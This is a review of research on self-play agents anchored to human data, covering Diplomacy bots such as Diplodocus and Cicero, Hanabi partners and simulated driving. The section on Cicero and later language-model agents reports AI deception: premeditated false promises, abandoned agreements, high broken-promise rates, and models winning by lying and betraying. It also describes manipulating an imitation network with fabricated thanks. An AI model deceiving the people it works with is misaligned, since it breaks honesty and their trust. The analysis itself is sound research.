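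0.10 × 0.20 − 0.90 × 0.01 = +0.011

so BRBot attacks. But if leaving the province open would cost the neighbor 0.2, a real player is likely to notice. Even Diplodocus's most human-like training type, at λ = 0.1, leaves it open only about 1.5% of the time, which changes the expected gain to

0.015 × 0.20 − 0.985 × 0.01 ≈ −0.007

Diplodocus would therefore not attack, which would be the right choice against people who defend at least that reliably. The penalty leaves the small mistakes in the imitation policy mostly unchanged, so Diplodocus can still learn to exploit them, and real players are more likely to share these mistakes.

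BRBot also never trains against opponents that adapt to exploit it. The six imitation players make the moves people usually make in each position, even when BRBot is open to an unusual attack. BRBot can therefore finish training with habits that a stronger opponent would exploit.

Gray and colleagues' earlier best response to an imitation policy also did well against six copies of DipNet but worse against other opponents. In Jacob and colleagues' mixed pool, it averaged 16.1%, about half of piKL's best score there.

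Three Diplomacy experts later reviewed the new BRBot's games against people without knowing which agent had played them. One judged it better than an average human player. Another thought it succeeded mostly when its neighbors made severe mistakes, and the third noticed that it missed very obvious defensive moves when it had few units.

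## How the agents fared against people

Programs built on human data do not play quite like people, so games among programs could not show how well the penalty works with human partners. Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents (Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA) in a tournament with human players between the end of December 2021 and April 2022.

### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and webdiplomacy.net. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. All seven players were anonymous, so people knew that one was a program but not which one. This was meant to stop them from ganging up on the program, which would have been an easy target for six players to agree on.

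Players had five minutes per turn. At the start of each game year from 1909, a game had a 20% chance of ending without warning, rising to 40% from 1913. Under this rule, about 59% of the games that nobody had won should end by the start of 1912. The agents had trained with the same rule. Appen, the contractor that ran the event, misapplied it and ended roughly the first 80 games too early before the researchers noticed and corrected the mistake.

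Appen paid people by the hour instead of by result, because prize money would have given friends a reason to help each other secretly. The tournament page on webDiplomacy also lists $10 for each completed game and a bonus for playing ten in a week. Hourly pay stopped when a player was eliminated, so people had a small financial reason to avoid elimination but none to win.

Players discussed the event in a forum thread, *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open* (2022), where one of them kept a log of the scores. The organizers had promised there to publish a ranking, which was the main incentive to play well. The ranking was based on each player's total score divided by the number of games plus three, so that nobody could top it with one or two lucky games.

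### What the scores can distinguish

The paper ranks the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games. These are the top six and DORA:

| Rank | Player | Rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% (±4%) | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% (±6%) | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% (±4%) | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% (±9%) | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% (±3%) | 57 |
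| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% (±4%) | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% (±3%) | 50 |

The ratings extend the Elo system from chess to seven players. A player's expected share of the score is proportional to

10^((r + b)/400)

where r is the player's rating and b is the advantage of the power they are playing. Bakhtin and colleagues estimated both from the tournament games. France had the largest advantage, at +59, and England the smallest, at −43. In a game between seven equally rated players, France would expect 19.7% of the score and England 10.9%. The ratings therefore correct for luck in the draw for powers, as well as for the strength of the opponents.

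The margins in the table are standard errors. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. A lead of 2.8 standard errors would rarely happen by chance. Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot is 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance, as could its lead over the second-ranked player. BRBot's lead over DORA is two standard errors.

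Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not show Diplodocus to be better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. If the true gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is 4 points, each agent would need to play about 400 games, eight times as many as it did, for that gap to reach two standard errors.

DORA's score is within half a standard error of an equal share, 14.3%, so it did about average among people despite its unfamiliar conventions. Of the 39 people in the ranking, 28 finished above it and 11 below. Diplodocus-High took 27% of the score, which left its six opponents an average of about 12.2% each, so it scored more than twice as much as the average person it played.

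The tournament does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Diplodocus started from human data and trained with the penalty, while DORA did neither. HumanDNVI and its frozen variant, which started from human data but had no penalty, did not play.

SearchBot, which also has no penalty, had scored 26.6% in anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net, almost the same as Diplodocus. The results are not directly comparable, because the organizers of Diplodocus's tournament sought experienced players. Still, SearchBot's result shows that a program without the penalty could do well against people if it used networks trained on human games.

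### Two separate rounds

The four agents that the paper presents side by side did not play at the same time. An organizer explained afterward in *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open* that the "baseline" bots came in for the second half, for comparison with the main bot. webDiplomacy's records show a first round from December 30 to February 16 and a second from February 22 to April 19, with the agent using a different account in each.

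If the organizer's account is right, the 80 or so games that Appen cut short were all Diplodocus games. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt Diplodocus. A leading player had less time to reach 18 centers, and an expert who reviewed the games noticed that Diplodocus-Low ran out of time in a few it was winning. But an early end also protects a player whose position is about to collapse.

The human players may also have changed between rounds, since some joined late and those who stayed had gained practice or grown tired. One regular who was on a losing streak in February blamed a stronger bot and possibly fatigue. The ratings correct for who played in each game, but not for changes in how well a person played, because each person has a single rating for the whole event.

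No one appears to have repeated the tournament, so the player's log in *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open* is the nearest thing to an independent check. On January 31, after about 64 games, the agent's average in the log was 26.63%, while two regular players had averages of 26.65% and 26.23%. The player also wrote that the agent's style changed dramatically around game 50, which would fit one version of Diplodocus replacing the other. A few days later, the agent was ahead of the top five people's average with every power except Austria.

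A participant in *Bot Talk* (2022), a later thread, recalled that the agent finished the first round on about 27% and the best person on about 23%, which matches the published figures. The participant called the result impressive, but "not chess bot levels of impressive".

Players quickly noticed that the second-round bot was weaker. The same participant remembered its odd habit of opening as Russia with moves to Armenia and Silesia, which threaten Turkey and Germany at once. Habits like this could reveal the bot even in an anonymous game. If people did recognize DORA, they may have ganged up on it, which would have lowered its score. The published results do not address this possibility.

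webDiplomacy lists 208 finished games, slightly more than the paper's 200. The agent won or survived to a draw in 88 of the 108 first-round games (81%), but in only 57 of the 100 in the second round. Part of this gap may come from the early endings, which gave opponents less time to eliminate the agent. The second-round agents actually won outright a little more often, with six wins to the first round's four.

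The organizer also wrote that the two baseline bots appeared unable to beat strong humans. That is fair for DORA but understates the performance of BRBot, which ranked above 36 of the 39 people.

### The contest among programs

Bakhtin and colleagues had also tested their agents among programs, where they could run 1,000 games per agent. They added each agent in turn to a fixed group of eight programs, drew all seven players at random for each game, and kept the games in which the tested agent appeared.

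| Agent | Among programs (±1%) | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% (±4%) |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% (±4%) |
| HumanDNVI, frozen proposals | 20% | – |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% (±4%) |
| HumanDNVI | 15% | – |
| HedgeBot | 14% | – |
| DORA | 13% | 13% (±3%) |

Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by ten points here, about seven standard errors, whereas the tournament could not distinguish the two agents. But the choice of opponents favors Diplodocus, because five of the eight programs choose their orders with its own search method, DiL-piKL, and so behave much like the players it trained with.

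BRBot scored closer to Diplodocus among people than among programs. This may be chance, since BRBot's two scores are only a little more than one standard error apart. It may also be because BRBot is good at punishing mistakes, and the tournament included beginners, who make many.

The contest gives better evidence than the tournament that the penalty improves results beyond what human data alone achieves. Diplodocus and the frozen variant both start from networks trained on human games, yet Diplodocus scored eight or nine points more. Some of that lead could come from using a penalized search during the contest games.

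The agents compared during training all used the same search in test games, which removed this difference. Diplodocus-High still scored far higher than HumanDNVI and predicted human orders better, although both started from human data.

However, those predictions come from the proposal network, while the agent chooses its final orders through search. They show that Diplodocus-High kept a good model of human play, but not how closely its own orders resembled people's.

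### Three blind reviews

Three experts reviewed the tournament games blind. Each read seven games by each agent, one per power, and no two experts read the same game.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest** | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| **Most human-like** | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| **Preferred ally** | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

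The experts chose one of the two Diplodocus agents in every answer. On any one question, three experts choosing at random would all pick a Diplodocus agent one time in eight, so the table alone is weak evidence. The written comments are more useful because they describe what the agents did.

All three experts thought DORA played badly. One said that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Another saw it attack Italy, its only ally, while playing France. The first expert thought some of its support orders were quite good, but that it misjudged what people would do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. The expert also noted that DORA did not account for vindictive players, who may retaliate even when another move would serve them better. DORA had trained only with copies of itself, which chose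 moves for their expected score, so it had little chance to learn about grudges.

BRBot had the opposite problem, offering help to almost everyone. The first expert called it hyperactive and said that signaling friendship to every power is the same as signaling it to none, especially if the player still attacks when it sees an opening. Some of its signals were excellent, and the expert called one exceptional, a move as Russia from Warsaw back to Moscow in the fall of 1901. But as Turkey, it supported another player's army into Smyrna, one of Turkey's home centers. The other two experts also complained of random or nonsensical support orders.

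BRBot's training may explain this. Its six partners all followed the imitation policy, which takes players' previous orders as part of its input. An odd support order that happened to make this policy cooperate more with BRBot would have helped in every training game, whether or not a person would respond the same way.

The experts disagreed most about Diplodocus-Low. The first called it exceptional and praised its recoveries from losing positions, and the third rated it very strong. The second called it very weak because it abandoned its own position to pursue "questionable adventures" that mostly failed. In one game as England, it had units in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. The first expert also found it too aggressive at times, so the two partly agreed on its style. Each expert saw only one game per power, so the second may have read some of its worst games.

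The first expert found Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring", with little interest in cooperating. The second admired its discipline in leaving weak allies alone when it could have taken their centers, but also saw games in which it fought everyone. The third thought it signaled and matched support orders much as a person would. Its weakness was that it kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had refused the offer or was even attacking the agent.

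### How much novelty survived

The best evidence that Diplodocus found good moves of its own is the third expert's comment that some of Diplodocus-Low's plays were not what they would expect from a person, but were "outright stronger than a human player would make". The first expert noticed something similar in a game where Diplodocus-High played Austria, which starts in central Europe. The agent moved into Scandinavia to capture its last few centers, and the expert doubted that the training data held many examples of that.

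The expert who praised the unexpected plays had seen them in games with people, who had never trained with the agent. This makes it more likely that the plays were good because of the rules or ordinary human reactions, not a private convention. But the review does not describe the plays, so readers cannot check which ones depended on another player's response.

Bakhtin and colleagues also did not publish a count of unusual moves. Brown and Sandholm, by contrast, reported that Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals do. A similar count for Diplodocus would be fairly easy because the tournament games are public and the imitation policy gives a probability for every order. Researchers could find the orders that people almost never give and see how those turned out.

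Comparing the two versions gives some indirect evidence. The freer of the two player types in Diplodocus-Low's training had a λ of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 in Diplodocus-High's, so it needed only a hundredth of the expected gain to prefer an unusual action. The reviews suggest that this made Diplodocus-Low bolder. Yet the two versions scored within one percentage point of each other among both people and programs, so the extra freedom in training had no measurable effect on scores over this range.

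### What "human-compatible" meant

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to train a policy that was both strong and "human-compatible". Their results include several measures of compatibility: the agent's score in games with people, how accurately it predicted human orders, and experts' opinions of how human it seemed and whether they would want it as an ally. Diplodocus did well on all of them, though doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the others.

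BRBot scored well among people, ranking sixth, but two experts called its cooperation poor, and the first expert thought its constant signaling limited its results. The first expert also named Diplodocus-High the most human-like of the four agents but the one they would least like to work with, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself".

People may want an agent as an ally partly because of its weaknesses. The first expert preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because they could easily predict what would make it change sides, which an ally might exploit. The same expert would have loved to share a board with DORA, expecting a much better chance of winning outright.

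None of the measures shows whether people gained from working with an agent. Paquette and colleagues had counted how often DipNet's support for other powers made a difference, but Bakhtin and colleagues published no such figure for Diplodocus. They also did not publish a comparison of how its allies and its other opponents scored.

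## Diplomacy with conversation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk privately before each turn. This makes coordination easier for people, but an agent trained by self-play could invent its own language, which would leave it unable to make offers to people or accept theirs. In the no-press game, DORA could still move and defend without partners.

Each message in Diplomacy has to be fluent and fit the board, the earlier conversations and the sender's plans. Players who receive a muddled proposal can ally with someone else. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that Meta's agent Cicero, published in late 2022, sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Cicero had to share people's language and their tactical habits, and its designers used human data for both.

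### An anchor that reads the conversation

Cicero's anchor policy is an imitation network that predicts orders from the board, recent orders and the conversation so far. Its training data came from webDiplomacy, whose records included almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games. When a new message arrives, the anchor's predictions change, and Cicero then runs DiL-piKL, the search that balances expected score against closeness to the anchor.

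The search matters because anyone could have manipulated a pure imitation agent by thanking it for promises it had never made. In one position, the imitation network gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Brown and colleagues then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The network then gave the convoy to Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as evidence of one.

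Cicero chooses its own orders by the same trade-off, with λ set to 0.003. Suppose that after Russia's message the anchor gives Belgium ten times the probability of Norway. Cicero would still go to Norway if that raised its expected score by more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points. Diplodocus, with a λ of 0.0001, would need a gain of only 0.02 points. Cicero therefore stays closer than Diplodocus to what people would do after the same conversation, but it can still ignore a suggestion that would greatly lower its expected score.

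To predict the other players, Cicero uses six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, scaled by how uncertain the position's value is. If keeping a promise would leave the other player much worse off, the low-λ types in the search tend to break it, and Cicero becomes less confident that the promise will be kept. It has no separate lie detector during play.

Because conversations are private, Cicero predicts what each of the other players will do separately, using only its own conversation with that player. If Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, its prediction for France cannot take that message into account.

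### From a message to a reply

Brown and colleagues illustrate the process with a game in which Cicero, as France, is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero has just proposed a truce that would let England attack Russia and France attack Italy. The table shows how three possible replies change Cicero's plans.

| England's answer | Cicero's assessment | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Will leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | 85% chance that England withdraws to the North Sea | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
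| Refuses, because France has fought it all game | About 90% chance that England attacks | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
| Will leave if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Moving those armies would leave France too exposed | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies in place |

In the first answer, England's message makes a withdrawal more likely under the anchor, and the search checks whether withdrawing would also serve England's interests. Cicero's best response to the new prediction is to pull back its own fleet. Cicero's orders and the orders it would like England to give together form what Brown and colleagues call an intent. For England's half, Cicero picks the orders that are best for Cicero from those England is reasonably likely to give.

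A dialogue model then writes a message that fits the intent. Here the message might confirm that France's fleet is going back to the North Atlantic. Cicero recalculates the intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest intent.

Meta built the dialogue model by further training a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on the human messages. To make it follow a plan, the researchers needed to label each message with the orders it implied. The orders that players gave were unreliable labels, since players lie and change their minds. So they trained another network to infer the orders from the conversation, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. On a small test set, the inferred orders matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

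Two experts then reviewed messages that the dialogue model had written in 126 game situations. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% when the model had not received an intent. They rated only 37% as notably good by the standard of an average player, compared with 29% without an intent.

Several filters check each draft before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in the games against people they rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter blocks messages that seem to contradict the plan. A third estimates how each draft would change the recipient's orders and, when the choice matters enough, discards the worst three of eight drafts. This helps Cicero avoid telling an opponent where it is about to attack.

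### Self-play without conversation

Cicero's value network, like Diplodocus's, came from self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. The agents exchanged no messages during training because simulating conversations in millions of positions would have taken far too much computation. Brown and colleagues therefore had to preserve the effects of conversation in another way.

The program used a single anchor for all seven players' orders. Suppose that people playing France and Italy always agree to attack Munich, with France attacking and Italy supporting in half of the games, and the reverse in the other half. Separate anchors would record only that each player attacks half the time. If the program drew their orders independently, one would attack and the other support in only half of the games. A joint anchor records that one always attacks while the other supports, even though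 the network isn't given the messages they used to coordinate.

The researchers tested value networks trained in different ways by using them in an agent that played alone against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders. The network trained with the joint anchor scored 55%, compared with 47% for Diplodocus's training method and about 45% for imitation. Among programs that chose their orders independently, Diplodocus's method did better, 26% to 22%. Which network was more accurate depended on whether the other players could coordinate.

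Brown and colleagues base their case for human data on DORA's results with people and on earlier negotiation bots whose English decayed during self-play. They did not train a conversational agent without human data themselves. Their own tests compare different ways of using human games, and they support penalized self-play over imitation.

Their simulations also show that artificial partners can give misleading results once agents talk. Cicero scored 32.0% against six conversational imitation agents, but only 13.7% when it stayed silent. This gap is not strong evidence for its diplomacy, because a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%, and removing the intents, which experts judged to have improved the messages, did not lower the score. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies, so they cooperated with whoever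 talked most. Six copies of Cicero were much harder to influence this way, and the talkative version scored 15.7% against them, barely above an equal share.

### The online league

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league on webDiplomacy between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. The site told users that it took part in AI research, but Cicero's 82 opponents did not know they were playing an AI. One opponent mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody identified Cicero during play.

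Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The top player in that group of 19 averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

These scores are similar to those of agents that cannot talk. In no-press games against people, SearchBot had scored 26.6% and Diplodocus-High 27%. The opponents and rules differed, so conversation may still have helped Cicero, but a score of about 26% does not prove skill at negotiating. Meta did not enter a silent version of Cicero in the league, which would have been a more direct test.

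The orders in those games give better evidence of cooperation. Brown and colleagues counted how often a player gave or received support for a move that was actually made, and how often support between players changed the outcome. They also calculated what Diplodocus-High would have ordered in the same positions, and what Cicero planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken.

| Average per game | Support matched by the right move | Support that changed the outcome |
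|---|---|---|
| Human players | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Cicero | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, before talking that turn | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Conversation evidently helped Cicero coordinate, though people still coordinated more with each other. The comparison somewhat favors Cicero's final orders, because the other players had planned their moves after talking to Cicero, and Diplodocus-High could neither read those conversations nor reply to them.

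### An independent evaluation

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how much of Cicero's success came from communication. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. The human players knew that some opponents were programs. Before each negotiation, they recorded the orders they intended to give, and during it they marked their own lies and the messages from others that they suspected were lies.

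Cicero played strongly, winning 20 of the 24 games, but it also filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, copies of Cicero would have won about 14 games. The people were also usually outnumbered by copies with the same learned habits, whereas in the league Cicero had been the only non-human player in each game.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the recorded intentions to measure persuasion. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient gave a suggested order that had not been in their original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9%. People persuaded Cicero even less often, in 8.6% of attempts.

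The researchers also ran 180 games among seven Ciceros, in which three could send messages and four could not. Sending messages about game actions gained players only 0.2 more supply centers than sending random messages from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 centers. Communication therefore made little difference among copies of Cicero, which already predict each other well. People might respond differently, so these games don't show how a silent Cicero would do with them.

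When people were looking for Cicero, they usually identified it. Their accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Cicero had gone unnoticed in the league partly because nobody expected an AI.

### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Brown and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They support this mainly by pointing to the design. The dialogue model writes from the orders Cicero actually plans to give, and no part of the system invents a false plan to announce. The filter for harmful messages does not write lies, though it can make Cicero withhold information.

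Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* (2024) that Cicero had engaged in premeditated deception. In their leading example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone moved there, and afterward told Germany that England believed the promise. They point out that a later change of plan cannot explain this case, because Cicero had already planned the attack when it made the promise.

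The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cicero can mislead a partner without any component designed to lie. An intent covers only specific orders for the current turn and the next few phases. A vague promise to protect someone or remain an ally may not correspond to any of those orders, so it can be insincere even when the plan behind the message is sincere. The dialogue model also learned from people who often make such promises, including ones they do not mean to keep. Cicero does not track its commitments from turn to turn, and it will abandon an agreement if its search finds another action with a sufficiently higher expected score.

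Wongkamjan and colleagues provide the only counts in this dispute. Their software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. By this measure Cicero was the more reliable partner, but only about half of the flags were correct, and the software could not detect a broken alliance that wasn't tied to a specific order. It might well miss a case like the North Sea promise.

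The players had the opposite impression, suspecting 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But they were poor judges, catching only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. Some of their suspicion may have come from Cicero's inconsistency. In one of Meta's test games, it suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to the same move.

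People also lied more often to Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, about 5%, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge.

### Language-model agents since Cicero

Newer language models already write fluent English, so researchers no longer need Diplomacy messages to teach an agent to talk. They still have to decide where the agent's tactics should come from, and recent projects have made different choices.

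Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, kept the human anchor without the conversation. They generated games with DipNet, the 2019 imitation network, and used piKL with DipNet as the anchor to calculate better orders. They then trained a language model to reproduce those orders one unit at a time. The model never trained directly on human games, but DipNet, which supplied both the positions and the anchor, did.

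DipLLM scored 29.4% against six copies of DipNet. The same language model without the additional training scored 9.9%, below an equal one-seventh share, so general knowledge was a poor substitute for learning from the search. In a pool of programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither using search during play. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. However, their comparison leaves out Cicero's dialogue, and DipLLM played only against programs.

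*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents an open test system that relies on prompting alone. The system describes the board to an ordinary language model in text, lists the legal orders, and lets the model negotiate with the other players. The models need no Diplomacy-specific training, although their general training may have included text about the game. Duffy and colleagues also mention Richelieu, a 2024 language-model agent that used self-play to improve.

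The prompted models could talk to anyone but often played badly, which is roughly the opposite of DORA's weakness. In the main benchmark, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders. One small model, Mistral-Small, told its units to hold in 58.9% of its orders, which wastes most of a player's chances to advance. More aggressive instructions reduced that to 24.1%. With the same kind of prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France, up from three.

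Using GPT-4o as a judge, Duffy and colleagues also found that four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, and that promises of support were among the least reliable. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, and most messages contain no promise. The judge's decisions were only moderately consistent. Still, the results suggest that a model can communicate in its partner's language without being a dependable ally.

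A public contest among language models in June 2025 gave a similar impression. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) attributed the best results to models that lied to and betrayed the other players. Such tactics can work in Diplomacy, but a contest among models cannot show how people would respond to them.

Duffy and colleagues, whose conference paper appeared in March 2026, had left games with human opponents to future work, and DipLLM had not played people either. Both projects can rank programs against each other, but neither has shown that its agents can keep a human ally.

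## Other games, driving, and methods that use no human data

Most of the evidence on human-regularized self-play outside Diplomacy comes from the card game Hanabi and simulated driving. Researchers in both areas have also trained agents without human data, sometimes with good results.

### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi players depend on shared conventions, as Diplomacy players do, but they share one score and have no reason to betray each other. Jacob and colleagues had tested their Hanabi search only with imitation networks. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* extended the penalty to training and tested the resulting agent, piKL3, with people. The method has three steps:

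1. The researchers trained an imitation network on about 235,000 two-player games from the site BoardGameArena. They used it to generate new games by penalized search, with λ values around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained a second network on those games. The second network imitates players of different strengths.
2. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play well with the second network.
3. During real games, a further search corrects serious mistakes that the agent makes in unfamiliar positions.

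In the second step, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)

where τ is the original imitation network and λ is 0.1. An action that people choose 1,000 times less often than the usual one needs an expected gain of 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.7 of Hanabi's 25 points. This filters out odd moves that gain slightly more only because of a quirk in the partner network.

In the first experiment, 56 testers of all skill levels each played one game with piKL3, one with an unpenalized best response to the first imitation network, and one with a human expert. They did not know which partner was which.

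| Testers | With a human expert | With the unpenalized agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 (±1.5) | 16.7 (±1.3) | 17.2 (±1.3) |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 (±2.7) | 14.8 (±2.4) | 14.5 (±2.6) |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 (±2.3) | 19.5 (±1.6) | 18.5 (±1.8) |
| 14 experts | 23.1 (±0.6) | 16.9 (±2.4) | 19.3 (±2.1) |

The researchers concluded that both agents were better partners for strangers than the human experts were. The evidence is modest, since piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent. The penalized and unpenalized agents are practically tied.

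The clearest result is that experts did especially well with each other. The researchers attribute this to a few well-known sets of conventions that serious players learn from forums and discussion channels. Experts lost that advantage when paired with other strangers. An agent's compatibility with people therefore depends on which people it plays with, and these agents had learned from BoardGameArena data, where few of these experts play.

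In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the unpenalized agent, and got a perfect 25 in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Both agents had learned from human games, so the comparison cannot show what the data contributed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because piKL3 had a better model of human play and an extra search.

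### Thirty minutes of human driving

Self-play alone gives a driving agent no reason to prefer the right side of the road to the left. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, gave agents a reward of 1 for reaching a destination in time and none for obeying traffic rules. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. They regularized self-play toward a network trained to imitate 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's public recordings.

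The penalty was proportional to KL(τ‖π), the reverse of piKL's, so it mainly discouraged agents from abandoning common human actions.

The researchers tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. In self-play, one agent controlled every car. In replay, it controlled one car while the others repeated the movements Waymo had recorded.

| Agent | Reached goal, self-play | Collided, self-play | Reached goal, replay | Collided, replay |
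|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The unpenalized agent's collision rate tripled when it drove with others instead of copies of itself. DORA's results similarly fell when it played with others. The penalized agent did better than the unpenalized one on every measure in the table.

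Cornelisse and Vinitsky also measured likeness to people as the average gap between an agent's position and the recorded driver's. In the 200 training scenes, the penalty cut this gap from 1.32 to 0.54 and lowered the share of cars reaching their goal by about one percentage point. The imitation network's gap was smaller, at 0.31, but its cars reached their goal only about half the time. The penalty therefore brought agents most of the way to the imitation network's likeness to people, with almost no loss in task success.

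The replay test favors human-like driving because recorded cars cannot react. A person drove through each scene, usually without a crash, so an agent that copies that person's path and timing is fairly safe. An agent that arrives two seconds early may hit a car whose driver would have braked in real life.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, partly corrected for this by counting collisions that the agent itself caused. They also trained for 20 billion simulated steps, compared with 140 million in the earlier work, and subtracted a point for crashing or leaving the road. They varied the amount of human driving behind the anchor:

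| Human driving | Collisions the agent caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of driving data provided most of the benefit. An imitation-based program trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice as often as the agent. With the penalty, the agent left the road more often, and its trips took 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8. The score ignored arrival time as long as the car arrived before the scene ended, so driving like a person would lower the score more in a task that rewarded speed.

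The agent in the newer paper rarely crashed, even without human data. In the closest comparison from 2024, where the agent controlled only the car that had recorded the scene, the unpenalized version collided 28% of the time. The papers differ in several ways, but much more training and an explicit penalty for crashing evidently prevented most such collisions.

*SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human driving, but uses a large model as the anchor. None of these projects put its agents on the road with people. Cornelisse and colleagues found that even their penalized agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time in the 200 most difficult scenes.

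### AlphaStar and exploration

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, was also trained with a penalty for departing from a model that imitated human play. It played one-on-one, so it had no partner to be compatible with.

AlphaStar's penalty was meant to aid exploration and preserve variety. A useful StarCraft strategy takes a long series of coordinated actions, which an agent that starts by acting at random will rarely find. Self-play can also narrow an agent's repertoire until it can no longer handle other strategies. The penalty kept AlphaStar practicing a range of strategies that people use. A human anchor can therefore be valuable even in a game where human conventions do not matter.

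### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied how an agent can coordinate with a partner whose habits it knows nothing about. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers and scores 1 with a copy of itself. Nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so two agents trained separately will match only one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever is worth less, but it is the only one that stands out, and two strangers who both choose it for that reason will score 0.9.

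Other-play trains agents to make such choices. It uses relabelings of the game that leave the rules unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. The agent maximizes

the average, over all relabelings φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and J is their joint score. In effect, the program randomly renames the levers for one player in every training game, so the players cannot rely on a particular lever among the nine.

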